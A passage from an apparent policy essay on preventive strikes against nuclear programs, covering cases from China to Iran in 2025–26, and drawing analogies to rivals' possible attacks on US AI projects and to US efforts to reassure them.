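*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compiles the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. In its statistical tests, this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the program was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies were far apart. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

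The estimate for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues got the same numbers in 2020 when they reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps' own data and code. This confirms the calculation, but not that the cases were classified correctly.

The individual cases make the finding about retaliation hard to accept as it stands. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. India considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87. Indira Gandhi approved a strike and called it off at the last minute, and fear of condemnation was one of India's reasons for not attacking. The dataset covers both attacks and plans, but fear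 of the consequences may matter most when leaders decide whether to carry out a plan. There are too few attacks to measure that effect well.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had other causes. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked the heavy water plant in occupied Norway from 1942. Iran slightly damaged Osirak in 1980, days after Iraq invaded, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times from 1984. The United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War. Up to 2007, Fuhrmann describes only Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 as bolts from the blue.

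None of the three factors measures how well the attacker could see the program. Bas and Coe come closer by comparing attacks with American intelligence estimates. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, they used 219 cases. An attack was about 6 percent likely when analysts thought a program was less than four years from success, and 1.9 percent likely when they thought success was further off. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group.

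This supports the idea that governments wait until a weapon seems close. But at those rates the 219 cases can contain only between 4 and 13 attacks, so reclassifying one or two would change the result noticeably. Bas and Coe had to make several decisions about which attacks to count. For example, they left out the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because those were meant as punishment. They also had only American estimates and had to assume that other attackers' estimates were similar. Alarming estimates are also not always independent of the wish to attack, as Iraq in 2002 suggests.

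The figures also show how rare attacks are. Even when success looked close, about 94 percent of cases passed without one.

### China, North Korea and Syria

In the early 1960s American officials had little doubt that China was building a bomb. President Kennedy seriously considered stopping it. According to Fuhrmann, the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

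They were wrong about the timing. In a special intelligence estimate that August, analysts reported that the test site was nearly ready, but judged that China probably wouldn't have enough fissile material to test before the end of the year. They were expecting a plutonium bomb, but China tested a uranium one on 16 October. Better intelligence would probably not have led to an attack, though, because the main reasons for restraint were how damaging a war with China would be and the belief that a few Chinese bombs wouldn't change the balance of power much. In terms of the rule, p was close to 100 percent, but L was too small compared with C.

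The North Korean crisis of 1994 came closer to an attack. Inspectors had found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, and the country had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the secretary of defense, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The United States estimated that North Korea probably already had a bomb, but this evidently did not rule out an attack. Washington worried most about the plutonium in the spent fuel that North Korea was unloading from its reactor, which was enough for several more bombs.

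A war would have been terrible for South Korea, and the crisis ended with the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and new power reactors. In separate work, Bas and Coe argue that such deals are most likely either early in a program or late, when success seems near and the alternative is immediate conflict. The Agreed Framework looks like a late deal. Late deals have to be more generous, which gives a state that expects one a reason to turn down an early offer.

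Syria is the best comparison because two governments assessed the same reactor. By the spring of 2007, Israel had photographs from inside a reactor that North Korea was helping to build at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, since they had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on a bomb. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he told Olmert he couldn't justify an attack unless the agencies called it a weapons program. His second reason, which Fuhrmann quotes from the memoir, was that an unannounced attack "would create severe blowback", though the raid itself would be easy for the Air Force.

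Israel destroyed the reactor that September and lost little by doing so. Few leaders objected, and Syria did not retaliate. Israel made it easier for Syria to do nothing by not publicly admitting to the raid until 2018.

Uncertainty about the weapons program restrained the United States but not Israel. The rule explains this without assuming that either country misread the evidence. A Syrian bomb would have been a problem for the United States and perhaps a disaster for Israel, so Israel needed less proof. Bush also had a particular reason to want proof, because he had already gone to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

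### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, inspectors knew more about Iran's nuclear material than they had known about that of most earlier suspects. At the end of May, the IAEA reported that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Weapons designers prefer about 90 percent, and going from 60 to 90 takes little work. By the agency's measure, the stock was enough for nine bombs if Iran enriched it further.

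The dispute was over whether Iran was turning its enriched uranium into a weapon. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building one, and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the weapons program he had suspended in 2003. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over undeclared material and poor cooperation. A few days later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had no proof of a systematic effort to make a bomb.

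Israel attacked on 13 June. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps to weaponize its uranium and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps months. President Trump said Gabbard was wrong, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites.

A government could find a case for attacking Iran without believing that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Iran had already made the material, the remaining steps were short, and a small team could have carried them out where no inspector or satellite was watching. A government that feared this would have assigned x a high value. Waiting for proof of weaponization could have meant acting too late.

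Attacking Iran had also become less risky for Israel. In the previous year, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, and had destroyed much of Iran's air defense. The Syrian government, another Iranian ally, had collapsed. Israel had worried about Iran's nuclear program for two decades without openly attacking it, so the lower risk probably explains the timing of the attack at least as well as any new intelligence does.

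The attack then made Iran harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency could no longer check the highly enriched uranium, which it estimated at about 440 kilograms on the day the attacks began. When the United States and Israel started a much larger war on 28 February 2026, outsiders knew less about the uranium than they had before the first attack. That war is weaker evidence about the effect of nuclear uncertainty, because Trump and Netanyahu also spoke of destroying Iran's missiles and of Iranians replacing their government.

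### Does a test close the opportunity?

Iran, Iraq and Syria had never tested a bomb when they were attacked. This fits the hypothesis that a recognized test ends the opportunity for a preventive attack rather than triggering one. If so, AI's lack of a clear threshold removes an event that would end that opportunity, as well as one that could trigger an attack.

Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons. The United States was first and had no nuclear rival to fear, and Britain and France were allies of the strongest power. The other five were the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and each had an enemy that would have liked to stop it. None of the five suffered a preventive attack on its nuclear program after its first test.

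Tests have been less successful at ending discussion of an attack. Some Americans called for war on the Soviet Union after its first test in 1949, as an earlier section described. In 1969, during fighting on their border, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites, nearly five years after China's first test. American officials discussed a limited strike on North Korea after its sixth test, in 2017. Fuhrmann also reports that Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear installations in 1984, ten years after India's first explosion, although Bas and Coe read this as a plan to retaliate if India struck first. A test therefore makes an attack much less attractive but doesn't rule it out. A new nuclear power with only a few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them is still vulnerable for a while.

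The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these five countries were not a random sample. Programs that looked easy to destroy, such as Iraq's and Syria's, never got as far as a test. Those that did mostly belonged to countries that were large, well armed or protected by a powerful neighbor, which would have made them dangerous to attack even without a bomb. A government can also choose when to test, and it will prefer a moment when it feels fairly safe. Bas and Coe's model can't be used to check this, because it assumes that everyone learns at once when a state gets the bomb and that the risk of war then ends.

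Simply having a bomb may protect a country, even before a test proves it. India seems to have given up its plans to attack Kahuta after 1987, when Pakistan was close to a bomb and saying so, though Pakistan didn't test one until 1998. But a bomb that others only suspect protects less well, as the North Korean crisis showed. Iraq also fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, though none came near it. A test removes the doubt for everyone at once, including generals and politicians who would prefer not to believe the bomb exists.

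Signs that a test is coming can invite an attack. When the Soviet Union detected South Africa's test site in the 1970s, it asked the United States to help it attack the plant that was enriching South Africa's uranium, but Washington was not interested. If a test ends the opportunity to attack, an attacker has most reason to hurry when it sees preparations for one. A rival with no visible threshold gives no such warning, but it also never gives the attacker a clear reason to conclude that it is too late to attack. The temptation may therefore last longer but be weaker at any one moment.

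The most defensible version of the hypothesis is that nuclear tests have not triggered preventive attacks and have probably helped prevent some. Five cases are too few to support a stronger claim.

### Reassuring an uncertain rival

The discussion so far takes the rival's intentions as given. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could make an attack on its AI projects less likely by convincing other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They think such a promise would be very hard to believe if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain the power to trample it.

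A real rival would be less certain. It might doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it that way. Each doubt lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States will overpower it, so American promises don't need to reassure it as much.

The rule from the start of this section can put rough numbers on this. Take the frightened government that will attack if the risk is above 2 percent. If it is sure that the advantage is possible and that America will get it, it must believe that the chance of America abusing it is below 2 percent. If it gives each of the first two only an even chance, the combined risk is

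0.5 × 0.5 × (chance of abuse)

and it will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of abuse is below 8 percent. That is still a lot of trust to ask of an adversary, but it is four times less demanding. The promise may not need to last forever either, if the rival expects to catch up in a few years.

Patell and Guest see two difficulties that better diplomacy won't remove. First, an incentive strong enough to keep the United States to its word today might look trivial once AI had made the country vastly richer and stronger, and a president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary might lose few votes for it. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and the same leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power. Patell and Guest therefore also discuss measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible, though the most effective of these depend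 on technology that doesn't exist yet.

A rival's uncertainty may also extend beyond the government to private companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. These writers treated a company's achievement as a sign of American state power. If Chinese officials think the same way about today's AI companies, a White House promise about the government's intentions would also have to cover what the companies can do.

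Their argument also depends on what the rival is unsure about. The United States can more easily reassure a rival that is unsure whether the danger is real. It doesn't help if the rival is unsure whether it would notice the danger in time, because a government that expects to be surprised has to rely on the promise alone. The United States could reduce this second doubt by letting rivals see more of its progress, but if that progress turned out to be fast, seeing it would confirm their fears.
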